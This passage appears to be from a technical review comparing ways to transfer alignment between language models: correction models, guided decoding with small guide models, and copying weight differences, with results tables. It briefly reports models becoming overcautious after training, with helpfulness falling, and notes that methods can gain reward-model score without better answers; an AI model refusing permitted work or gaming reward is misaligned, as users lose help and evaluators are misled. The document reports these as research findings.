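To compare correction with ordinary alignment, Ji and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B itself on the same data. For this model, correction did at least as well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Alpaca without this training, corrected by Aligner, beat the version trained by RLHF by 24.4% on helpfulness and 21.9% on harmlessness. On helpfulness, it also beat the version trained by imitation by 23.1% and the version trained by DPO by 49.1%, and it matched both on harmlessness.

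The results were different for mathematics. On the MATH benchmark of school competition problems, the 7B version improved Llama2-7B-Chat by 12.8% but GPT-4 by only 0.1%. A small model can do little to improve a large model's answers to problems that only the large model can usually solve.

Developers can also train a model on the corrections, so that it no longer needs a separate correction model. Training Alpaca-7B to imitate Aligner's corrections made it 14.0% more helpful and 63.7% more harmless. Training it through RLHF or DPO, with the corrections as the preferred answers, raised harmlessness by about as much but lowered helpfulness by 38.9% and 51.3% respectively, because the model became overcautious.

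### MetaAligner and stated criteria

Aligner learns a single standard for a better answer. MetaAligner, by Yang and colleagues, takes the criteria in its prompt, so a user can ask it to improve an answer's honesty, humour or several qualities at once. Its training examples come from ordinary preference data with a label for each criterion.

The algorithm takes two answers to the same question and sorts the criteria into three lists: those on which the first answer is better, those on which the second is better, and those on which they tie. Each list that is not empty yields one training example. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who has asked which Asian country the assistant likes. The first answer names Kolkata and perhaps Xi'an, and the second names Thailand and Japan for their culture and history. Reward models give the first answer 0.12 for helpfulness, 2.15 for harmlessness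 and 0.43 for humour, and the second 0.37, 2.17 and 0.29. The pair yields two examples:

| Instruction | Answer to edit | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Improve harmlessness and helpfulness | Kolkata, perhaps Xi'an | Thailand and Japan |
| Improve humour | Thailand and Japan | Kolkata, perhaps Xi'an |

The instruction also describes each criterion in a sentence, and the algorithm shuffles the order of the criteria. If the answers had tied on humour, the instruction in the second example would have been to keep humour equal. The model thus learns from the same pair to edit in opposite directions, depending on the instruction. But the algorithm does not account for the size of each gap. Neither answer here is harmful, yet the algorithm still uses a difference of 0.02 to train the model on harmlessness.

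Training has three stages. All three use Aligner's loss and add the criteria to the prompt. The model first learns to copy answers. It then learns from the ties, by turning one answer into another that is equally good on the named criteria. In the last stage, it learns from the pairs in which one answer is better.

Yang and colleagues trained correction models with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, one of each size for each of three datasets. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data on helpfulness and harmlessness, to which they added humour. UltraFeedback covers instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. IMHI concerns explanations of people's mental health based on their social media posts, and experts rated these explanations for correctness, informativeness and professionalism. Each new dataset still required a new correction model, but a single one corrected the answers of all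 ten receiving models.

The scores are not comparable with Aligner's. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer before and after correction, and the gain is the difference between the two win rates. The table gives the gain on UltraFeedback in percentage points, averaged over its four criteria.

| Receiving model | 1.1B version | 7B version | 13B version |
|---|---|---|---|
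| Llama2-Chat-7B | 12.3 | 33.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama2-Chat-13B | 11.5 | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama2-Chat-70B | 13.1 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemma-instruct-2B | 11.9 | 38.9 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-instruct-7B | 9.4 | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.0 | 36.6 | 40.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 12.8 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 8.2 | 32.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.7 | 25.7 | 35.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.3 | 21.0 | 36.4 |
| Mean | 9.7 | 31.8 | 41.8 |

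The three versions' mean gains were 11.3, 21.7 and 23.0 points on HH-RLHF, and 14.4, 25.8 and 32.3 points on IMHI. GPT-4 had also supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, so the judge's scores on that dataset measured how well MetaAligner had learned the preferences of a closely related model. The smaller gains on HH-RLHF are better evidence because its labels came from small, independent reward models.

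Yang and colleagues observe that the gains usually shrink as the receiving model grows, and take this as a sign that small correction models struggle with powerful ones. Part of the effect arises because the larger model had less room to improve. Before correction, Llama2-Chat-7B beat the UltraFeedback references 16% of the time and Llama2-Chat-70B beat them 37% of the time. The 7B version of MetaAligner closed about 40% of the gap to 100% for both. After correction, the larger model's win rate was 64%, compared with 50% for the smaller one. MetaAligner must therefore have kept much of what was good in the original answers, since it would otherwise have brought both models to the same level.

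A correction model can be much smaller than the model it corrects, but only up to a limit, which the 1.1B version reached. It barely improved GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet on UltraFeedback, and it made Claude's answers 3.83 points worse on harmlessness. The 13B version improved Claude's answers by 21.17 points on the same criterion.

Correction also made answers worse on some mental health tasks. On finding the causes of depression in posts, the 1.1B version of the corrector made Llama2-Chat-13B's answers 25 points worse, and the 7B version made them 12 points worse. MentaLLaMA-33B, which specialises in mental health, gained only 4 to 11 points overall, and even the 13B version made it 8 points worse at detecting depression.

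Yang and colleagues compared MetaAligner with other methods on Llama2-Chat-7B. These are the average win rates against the reference answers:

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No further alignment | 56.6% | 15.9% |
| RLHF on a weighted sum | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Multi-objective DPO (a variant) | 69.0% | 34.1% |
| Target scores in the prompt | 72.7% | 31.5% |
| Aligner-7B | 74.7% | 43.2% |
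| MetaAligner-1.1B | 71.5% | 28.3% |
| MetaAligner-7B | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| MetaAligner-13B | 82.7% | 61.8% |

MetaAligner-7B beat every method that retrains the receiving model, and the 1.1B version roughly matched them on HH-RLHF with far less training. But the comparison favours correction in one respect, because two models work on each answer. The second is the same size as the first with MetaAligner-7B and nearly twice as large with the 13B version. A fairer test would also let MetaAligner's base model answer the questions directly after the same amount of training. Aligner was also at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues trained it on only one criterion per dataset. On those criteria it performed about as well as MetaAligner-7B.

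The 7B version was also trained with one stage left out at a time. Leaving out the stage that uses ties lowered the average win rate by 3.5 points on both datasets. Leaving out the warm-up on copying lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points, so copying first seems to matter little once the model has the other two stages.

### Correcting sentence by sentence

Aligner and MetaAligner correct an answer only once it is complete. If an early step in a calculation is wrong, every later step may depend on it, so the correction model has to solve the rest of the problem itself. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects one sentence at a time. The receiving model writes a sentence, the correction model copies or rewrites it, and the receiving model continues from the result, and so on until the answer is complete. The receiving model, which is the larger of the two, still does most of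 the reasoning, but from a corrected starting point. It must be able to continue a partly written answer, which not every interface allows.

Each training example contains a question, the answer so far, the next sentence and a correction of that sentence. GPT-4 and two large open models wrote the corrections, with instructions to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones. The loss is again the negative log-probability of the correction.

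The clearest results are in mathematics, where the judge only had to check answers against known solutions. On the easier levels of MATH, a 2B correction model raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 6.1 points, and an 8B model raised it by 11.3. The 8B model also improved Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 points. A 70B correction model did only slightly better, with a gain of 3.6 points after 15 rounds, which supports the idea that most of the skill comes from the model being corrected. In a separate comparison on Llama3-8B-Instruct, training by imitation lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, while DPO raised it by 0.3 and Stream Aligner raised it by 5.8.

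The results on helpfulness and harmlessness are much less steady, and a developer would have to know in advance when to stop the correction cycle. Lou and colleagues report that a 2B correction model improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%, but both figures come from round 7. At round 3, the gains were 76.1% and 9.7%. In six of the seven rounds before round 7, harmlessness was worse than without correction, by as much as 32.7%. By round 10, the helpfulness gain had fallen to 9.9%, which the researchers attribute to wordy answers.

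Lou and colleagues also compare these figures with gains of 21.3% and 7.2% for Aligner. Those numbers are identical to Aligner-2B's results on HarmfulQA, but Stream Aligner's test prompts came from another dataset, so the comparison does not show which method makes answers safer.

### Correction without a special model

A correction model is only worth training if it does better than asking a model to revise its own answer. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner-7B with two ways of asking. One used prompts from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. The other asked the model to criticise its answer before improving it. Aligner-7B did best in six of eight comparisons across four receiving models. GPT-4's helpfulness improved more with self-criticism (26.6%, against 17.5% with Aligner), but its harmlessness improved less (15.3%,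 against 26.9%). Llama2-13B-Chat became more harmless with the Constitutional AI prompts than with Aligner.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when Llama2-Chat-70B revised its own answers using MetaAligner's prompts. MetaAligner-7B, a tenth of the size, did better on six of seven criteria. It led by 14 to 20 points on harmlessness, humour and instruction following, but by less than one point on honesty, and it trailed by three points on UltraFeedback's helpfulness criterion. The better models could therefore already do part of the correction themselves in 2024.

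All the receiving models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. Later tests suggest that newer general-purpose models can correct answers about as well as models trained to do so. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, had several models correct answers from three base models, including Granite 3.3 8B, which IBM released in 2025. One corrector, w2s-aligner, appears from its name and prompt to be a version of Aligner. Another was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that the researchers only prompted to correct the answer. The table shows how often a panel of three reward models preferred the corrected answer to the original.

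| Correcting model | TruthfulQA | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2s-aligner (7B) | 79.4% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| ethical-aligner (7B) | 16.7% | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| granite-aligner (2B) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.3% | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86.3% | 92.1% | 88.1% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat w2s-aligner on five of six test sets, though by small margins. When three language models judged the same corrections, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won on all six. Special training can also do harm, as ethical-aligner made most answers worse. The granite-aligner results are weaker evidence for special training than they appear, because this model rewrites only answers it has flagged as harmful. Unchanged answers can't win a comparison with the originals, so the win rates probably cover only the flagged answers, which are the easiest to improve. The judges also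 disagreed often. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reward models reached 0.43 and the language models 0.28.

Azmat and colleagues also tested whether correction models leave good answers alone, counting an answer as flagged if the model changed much of its wording. On a set of mostly harmless answers, w2s-aligner flagged 86% to 90% of the harmful ones, depending on how the change in wording was measured. The figures imply that it also flagged 16% to 22% of the harmless ones, so it had only partly learned to copy good answers.

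The same question arises with correction models built on newer models. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of adapters for IBM's Granite 3.3 models. Adapters are small additions to a model's weights that developers can switch on when needed. One adapter identifies the kind of harm in an answer, such as social bias or violence, and the answer then goes to another adapter trained to correct that kind. The trained adapters corrected answers well, but the ordinary Granite models did about as well when asked to make the same corrections. The adapters were more useful for identifying the harm, where even the 2B Granite model matched or beat a 12B model from another family.

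This design also gives up much of the original promise. The adapters are fast because they reuse computations the model made while writing its answer. They lose this advantage on another model's answers, and developers cannot add them to a model they can access only through an interface. Campbell and colleagues also note that each answer goes to only one adapter, even if it contains several kinds of harm.

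*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports a September 2026 experiment in which Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive general-purpose model, rewrote bad medical advice using a fixed prompt. The rewritten answer had to be accurate and safe, keep the tone and stay within 25% of the original length. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how bad the advice was, the average score fell from 81.0 to 1.7, though a judge model from 2026 still scored 0.8% of the rewrites above 50. The experiment was designed to repair training data, so it does not show how well the same prompt would work on a current model's live answers, which usually contain far less to correct. But for text with obvious faults, a developer may be able to reuse a written instruction instead of a trained correction model.

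## The view that a small model can guide a larger one as it writes

Guided decoding changes how the receiving model chooses each word as it writes, whereas correction models rewrite existing text. A second model, called the guide, raises some of the receiving model's probabilities for the next token (roughly, a word) and lowers others, and the software picks a token using the adjusted probabilities. The receiving model's weights do not change. Researchers who favour this approach argue that a developer can train a small guide once and use it to align much larger models, and that users can change how much each preference counts for every answer.

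The idea that a small model can guide a larger one follows from the formula for the ideal aligned model, P(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x). The exponential factor is the same for every starting model, so a small model that supplied it word by word could guide any of them. But the reward is defined for a whole answer, and splitting it into rewards for single words makes those rewards depend on the model being guided.

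### From whole answers to the next word

Let s be the text so far and t a candidate for the next word. Among all the answers of the ideal model that begin with s, the share that continue with t is

Q(t | s) = P(t | s) × F(s, t) / F(s)

Here F(s) is the average of exp(r / β) over all the ways the frozen model might finish the answer from s, and F(s, t) is the same average when t comes next. The formula omits the prompt, which is the same throughout. Z(x) cancels out, but F is just as hard to compute because it averages over every possible ending.

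Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine. Half the time, the frozen model opens with "Take" and then is equally likely to give the correct dose (reward 2) or a wrong one (reward −2). Otherwise it opens with "Ask" and sends the user to a pharmacist (reward 0). With β = 1, F is 3.76 after "Take" and 1 after "Ask". The ideal model therefore opens with "Take" 79% of the time, since it almost always goes on to give the correct dose. Now suppose a weaker frozen model also opens with "Take" half the time, but then gets the dose right only one time in ten. F after "Take" drops to 0.86, and the ideal model opens with "Take" only 46% of the time. Even when the rewards are the same, a guide that is perfect for one receiving model can therefore be wrong for another.

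An ordinary reward model does not supply F. Developers usually train it only on complete answers, and *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can lead to poor choices when it scores incomplete ones. Scoring every candidate word also takes a lot of computing. Other methods let the frozen model finish the answer before scoring it, which takes much more computing still, according to *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

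Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, avoid word-level rewards. Their method adds random noise to the frozen model's activations just before the last layer and scores the resulting complete answers. It then shifts the noise towards the values that earned high rewards, and repeats. The method reached higher rewards than best-of-N sampling with the same number of answers, but the model still has to write many complete answers to each prompt.

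Another option is to train a value function, a model that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward of the finished one. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, multiply the frozen model's probability for the next stretch of text by exp(λV), where V is the average reward if the frozen model finishes the answer alone and λ takes the place of 1/β. This rule is ideal if guidance stops after the current step. In the medicine example, both opening words have an average reward of 0, so with λ = 1 the rule leaves each at 50%. The user then gets the correct dose 49% of the time, compared with 78% from the ideal model.

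### Guidance from models that are already tuned

Emulated fine-tuning (2023) and proxy-tuning (2024) take the missing factor from a pair of small models:

Q(t | s) ∝ P(t | s) × T(t | s) / U(t | s)

P is the large frozen model, T is a tuned small model and U is the same small model before tuning. If tuning doubled a word's probability in the small model, the method doubles it in the large one, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. By the algebra behind DPO, T / U for a whole answer equals exp(r / β) up to a factor that depends only on the prompt, where r is the reward the small model learned.

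For a single word, the small model's T / U equals F(s, t) / F(s). The approximation comes from applying that factor to the large model, which can steer the large model away from things that only it does well. For example, if the small model gets the dose right one time in ten and the large model half the time, the small model's factor makes the large one open with "Take" 46% of the time, when 79% would be ideal.

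Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, works with several criteria. Developers tune one model for each criterion, all from the same starting model, and the method picks the word t with the highest value of

Q₁(t | s)^w₁ × Q₂(t | s)^w₂ × …

Each single-criterion model is the starting model times exp(rᵢ / β), rescaled. Because the preference weights add up to one, raising each model to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives the starting model times exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / β), up to rescaling. This is the ideal model for the weighted criteria, and using it requires no reward model while generating text.

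This identity holds for whole answers. To avoid the sum over all possible answers, Shi and colleagues look for the single best answer, which rescaling does not change. They approximate this search by choosing the best word at each step, which does not always produce the best answer.

In one MOD example, a user asks for the best way to keep someone quiet. A model tuned for harmlessness suggested distracting the person, a model tuned for helpfulness suggested gagging them, and an equal mixture of the two gave detailed advice on harmless distractions. With three equally weighted criteria, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of a model made by averaging the three models' parameters. MOD was worse at balancing harmlessness with humour than RLHF trained on a weighted sum of rewards, and slightly worse than multi-objective DPO on safety.

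MOD removes the need to retrain for every set of preference weights, but a new receiving model still needs its own single-criterion versions. A variant of MOD avoids this by tuning small models and using them to guide a large frozen one.

### One guide for each criterion

GenARM (2025) trains small guides to give a reward for each word. A guide G is itself a language model, and its log-probability for a word serves as the reward. The reward for a whole answer is the sum over its words, which is log G(y | x). Developers train the guide on ordinary preference data, with this loss for a pair in which people preferred a to b:

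−log σ(βᵣ × (log G(a | x) − log G(b | x)))

This is the DPO loss without the starting model's probabilities, and βᵣ is a constant that scales the reward. Putting the word-level rewards into the formula for the ideal model gives the rule for the next word:

Q(t | s) ∝ P(t | s) × G(t | s)^(1/β)

A language model computes the probabilities of all possible next words at once, so the guide does not have to score candidates one by one.

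The word-by-word rule is still an approximation. It rescales the probabilities at every step so that they add up to one, whereas the formula for whole answers rescales only once. The difference matters when the frozen model and the guide disagree strongly about how a text continues. The whole-answer formula makes such a text less likely, an adjustment the word-by-word rule omits.

In principle, a guide with G(t | s) proportional to (F(s, t) / F(s))^β would remove the error, and the rule would give exactly the ideal next-word probabilities. But that guide depends on the frozen model, because F does, and training on preference pairs does not directly optimize for it.

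GenARM also differs from proxy-tuning by multiplying by the guide's own probability rather than by a ratio. Suppose a large model gives "Canberra" 70% and "Sydney" 30% as the capital of Australia, and a small model reverses these figures. Tuning the small model for politeness would leave the ratio at 1 for both words, so proxy-tuning would not change the large model's answer. With the same small model as a GenARM guide and β = 1, the product would be 0.21 for both words, and the probability of "Canberra" would fall to 50%. Training on preferences may remove some of these errors from a guide. Later comparisons of such guides score helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so they would not directly reveal a loss of factual accuracy.

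For several criteria, GenARM trains one guide for each and raises its probability to a power set by the preference weights:

Q(t | s) ∝ P(t | s) × G₁(t | s)^(w₁/β) × G₂(t | s)^(w₂/β) × …

The table applies this to three possible next words, with β = 1.

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness guide | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Harmlessness guide | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
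| Result with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Result with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With equal weights, A's value before rescaling is 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.2) = 0.224, B's is 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.112 and C's is 0.1 × √(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.347, gives the probabilities in the table. The two guides' probabilities for A and B are swapped, so their effects cancel out and A stays twice as likely as B. When harmlessness has a weight of 0.8, B becomes the most likely word, and none of the three models needs new training for this.

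### One guide for all preference weights

Lin and colleagues see two problems with GenARM. Every guide has to run at every word, and developers train the guides separately, so their rewards may conflict when the method combines them. PARM replaces them with a single guide that takes the preference weights w as an input and produces one set of probabilities for those weights:

Q(t | s) ∝ P(t | s) × G_w(t | s)^(1/β)

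To make the guide depend on w, PARM builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's weight matrix θ₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM uses two such pairs and puts a small square matrix in the middle of each:

θ(w) = θ₀ + c × (B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(w)A₂)

The number c is a fixed scale. The first product learns what the criteria have in common. In the second, a linear layer computes the entries of W₂ from the preference weights, so changing those weights changes the guide. Both square matrices were 4 × 4 in the experiments. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, as in Alpaca-7B, the added matrices contain about 65,600 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the weight matrix itself.

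Training repeats the following loop:

1. Draw a random set of preference weights.
2. Compute the guide's weights θ(w) from them.
3. For each criterion, draw a batch of answer pairs with labels for that criterion, and compute GenARM's loss on it.
4. Multiply each loss by the preference weight of its criterion and add the results.
5. Adjust the matrices and the linear layer to reduce this total, leaving θ₀ unchanged.

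The guide learns from all the criteria together, under many weightings. Lin and colleagues note that the solution for each set of weights is Pareto-optimal. This optimality applies to the training losses, and a weighted sum of losses does not define the same trade-off as a weighted sum of rewards.

Suppose answer A is one point more helpful than answer B and three points less harmless. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose A as the more helpful answer 73% of the time and as the more harmless one 5% of the time. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the weighted reward gap is −0.2, which slightly favors B. But PARM's loss is lowest when the guide gives A a 53% chance of winning, which is the weighted average of the two percentages. A very large gap on one criterion, such as a severe harm, therefore counts for less than it would in a weighted sum of rewards.

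### PARM's tests

The main test used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lin and colleagues trained on 8,000 examples and tested on 1,500. Alpaca-7B was both the frozen model and the starting point for the guides. For each method, they generated answers with eleven sets of preference weights, and two public reward models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The hypervolume was 113.38 for PARM, 99.34 for GenARM, 89.96 for MOD and 69.79 for averaging the weights of single-criterion models.

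One test prompt was a request for ways to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the guided model listed several methods. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused and suggested legal ways to save money on insurance. With equal weights, it gave steps for reducing the risk of getting caught, the first of which was to make only accurate claims.

Joint training alone explains little of the gain over GenARM. When the researchers gave a single guide an older adapter design, in which the preference weights have a more limited effect, its hypervolume was 101.81, barely above GenARM's. The rest of the gain came with the new adapter. The adapter's shared part also contributes, since a version with only the part that depends on the preference weights scored lower than the full adapter, at 104.42.

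The same 7B guides then steered Alpaca-65B. PARM reached a hypervolume of 121.73, compared with 114.76 for GenARM and 96.57 for the small-model variant of MOD. This is the clearest evidence that a guide can steer a model about nine times its size without new training. But the comparison includes neither the 65B model without a guide nor a 65B model trained on the same data, so it does not measure how much the guide improved the model or how much of the benefit of full training it delivered.

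In a third test, guides made from the 1.1B model TinyLlama steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and three public reward models scored the answers for 36 weightings of the criteria. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12, compared with 44.38 for GenARM and 42.92 for the MOD variant. With three criteria, PARM's single guide had a much larger advantage over separate guides.

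### What two groups found in 2026

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM mixes up the features of different criteria, which makes it hard to control. On one prompt, PARM's helpfulness score rose from 4.63 to 7.68 when the weight on helpfulness fell from 1.0 to 0.9. UniARM changes the adapter so that one part computes features that all criteria share. Another part uses a weighted mixture of short descriptions of the criteria to scale each feature and add a constant.

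UniARM also adds a second loss. Reward models score both answers in a pair, and the loss treats the one with the higher weighted sum of scores as better overall. Unlike PARM's loss, it accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. Adding this loss raised the hypervolume from 123.53 to 129.16. PARM's was 108.95, so most of UniARM's lead came from the new adapter.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, keep GenARM's guides but combine them differently. The common-agency method is named after an economic model in which several parties offer payments to one agent. Here, each criterion is a party and the frozen model is the agent. For each of the 50 most likely next words, a criterion's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its guide's probability to the frozen model's. A solver then sets an incentive for each word and criterion,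 between zero and the weighted score. Higher incentives make a word more likely but count as a loss to the criterion. The solver optimises each criterion's incentives while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the incentives settle.

The table compares the hypervolumes that the three groups found on the PKU-SafeRLHF data. All the guides had 7 billion parameters, and the column headings give the size of the frozen model. The figures can be compared only within a column.

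| Method | PARM tests, 7B | UniARM tests, 7B | Common-agency tests, 7B | PARM tests, 65B | UniARM tests, 65B | Common-agency tests, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 89.96 | 88.73 | 114.05 | 96.57 (variant) | – | – |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | 110.66 | 114.76 | 111.72 | 262.23 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | 102.64 | 121.73 | 120.85 | 221.96 |
| UniARM | – | 129.16 | – | – | 131.81 | – |
| Common agency | – | – | 261.26 | – | – | 356.32 |

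Xie and colleagues confirmed PARM's lead over GenARM, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite at both sizes. Chen and colleagues used several different settings from PARM's own tests, including smaller adapters for GenARM and a lower limit on answer length. Moving to the 65B model more than doubled GenARM's hypervolume in their tests but raised it by only about 15% in the other two sets of tests. It is therefore unclear whether one guide for all criteria is better than several. The common-agency results suggest that several are better, because the method reached only 176.60 with PARM's single guide.

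Chen and colleagues' method achieved a hypervolume 2.3 to 2.5 times that of the other methods, a gain of 129% to 155%, although they describe it as more than 200%. They prove that the game's outcome maximises the weighted sum of the scores, minus a KL penalty and a further penalty for making any word much less likely than before. They nonetheless present the game as an alternative to adding the criteria up into a single score.

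The common-agency method also differs from GenARM in more than how it combines criteria. It uses ratios, as proxy-tuning does, and its KL penalty was only a fifth as strong as GenARM's. With a penalty of nearly the same strength and a coarser set of preference weights, its hypervolume was about 219. That is still about twice GenARM's, so the weaker penalty alone probably does not explain the gain.

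The common-agency method's advantage over GenARM almost disappeared with three criteria. On helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the frozen model, its hypervolume was 7.26, compared with 7.17 for GenARM. It did better when balancing helpfulness with one other criterion, and worse when balancing harmlessness with humour. Chen and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 Chat was already so harmless that their method had little to add.

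All of these hypervolumes come from reward model scores. Chen and colleagues used the same reward models to set up their method and to evaluate it, and Xie and colleagues appear to have labelled UniARM's training pairs with the models that later scored its answers. UniARM's lead over PARM may therefore partly reflect a better fit to these reward models. Shi and colleagues warn that higher rewards do not fully justify a method, because a model can gain reward without giving better answers.

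### Guidance without preference weights

All these methods need someone to choose the preference weights. Robust multi-objective decoding, by Son and colleagues, instead calculates them, giving the most weight to whichever criterion is doing worst. The frozen model writes several candidates for the next stretch of text, and a value function for each criterion predicts the final reward each candidate would lead to. The method searches for the weights that make the expected result worst, then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value under those weights.

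The weights stay fairly even across criteria when the guidance strength λ is low, but most of the weight goes to one criterion when λ is high. In tests with up to ten criteria, the method did better on the worst-served criterion than competing methods did. The method suits cases in which no criterion may fall below an acceptable level, but users cannot ask for a particular trade-off.

### Which models a guide can work with

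Multiplying the probabilities of two models only makes sense if both choose from the same list of tokens. If one model splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful" and the other into "unhelp" and "ful", the guide has no probability for the token the frozen model is about to write. Shi and colleagues list a shared tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the one requirement of MOD. Averaging weights is more restrictive, because the models must have the same architecture and starting point.

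The frozen models and guides in the PARM, UniARM and common-agency tests all use the vocabulary of Meta's early Llama models. The tests therefore show that a guide can work with a larger model of the same kind, but not whether it can work with one from another family, as a developer with five unrelated models would need.

One answer to this objection is to score text instead of tokens. A value function that reads complete candidate passages, as in robust multi-objective decoding, can in principle use its own vocabulary. But Son and colleagues train their value functions on answers from the frozen model. This matters because, as in the medicine example, the value of a first word depends on how that model would continue. A new receiving model may therefore need new value functions.

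Guided decoding also needs the frozen model's word probabilities, so it cannot work through an interface that returns only text. A short list of probabilities may be enough. In the common-agency tests, adjusting only the ten most likely words gave a hypervolume of 313, compared with 328 for the hundred most likely. Even then, the interface would have to let the developer choose each word and have the model continue from it, which could mean a separate request for every word of the answer.

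## The view that alignment can be copied between models' weights or activations

Some researchers copy the change that training made inside one model and apply it to another. Only the receiving model then has to run, whereas correction models and guides leave that model unchanged and run a second model beside it. Researchers copy either a weight difference, which records how fine-tuning changed each weight, or a steering vector, which is a direction that software adds to a model's activations while the model generates text. Both methods need access to the receiving model's weights or activations, so they do not work with models available only through an interface.

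The formula for the ideal aligned model does not guarantee that such copying works. Its factor exp(r / β) multiplies the probabilities of answers, which a network computes from its weights through many layers. Two networks can give the same answers with very different weights, and the same change to both can then have different effects. How well copying works therefore depends on how similar the two models are internally.

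### Adding one version's training to the next

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, studied the simplest case, in which a new version of a base model appears after developers have already fine-tuned the old one. Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning on the same or similar data changes both versions in nearly the same way:

old tuned weights − old base weights ≈ new tuned weights − new base weights

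The left side is the weight difference, which anyone with both old models can compute. Adding it to the new base model should give roughly the model that new training would have produced. Here is the arithmetic for a model with only two weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Old tuned model | 0.58 | −0.25 |
| Weight difference | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| New base model | 0.53 | −0.17 |
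| New base model plus difference | 0.61 | −0.22 |

If training the new base model would have produced weights of 0.60 and −0.23, each copied weight is off by 0.01. In a real model, the same addition applies to billions of weights. Both versions need the same architecture so that every weight has a counterpart.

Lin and colleagues tried this in both directions with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 and 3.1 models. "Instruct" marks the versions that Meta fine-tuned itself. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

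| Model | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | School science (ARC) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 79.2 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 82.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 83.8 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 79.7 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
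| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 difference | 82.8 | 44.7 | 83.0 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 82.4 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |

Adding the old difference to the Llama 3.1 base model raised its instruction-following score from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Meta's own tuned version. The resulting model scored below Meta's version on four of the other five tests, including by 20 points in competition mathematics. On all five, it scored within 1.5 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct. It therefore has roughly the skills that the older training produced, and Meta's training for Llama 3.1 evidently improved mathematics more. Consistent with this, Llama 3.0 with the newer difference did much better in mathematics than Llama 3.0 Instruct.

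This was also an easy pair. The two base models score within two points of each other on all six tests, so a developer would gain little from moving to the newer one.

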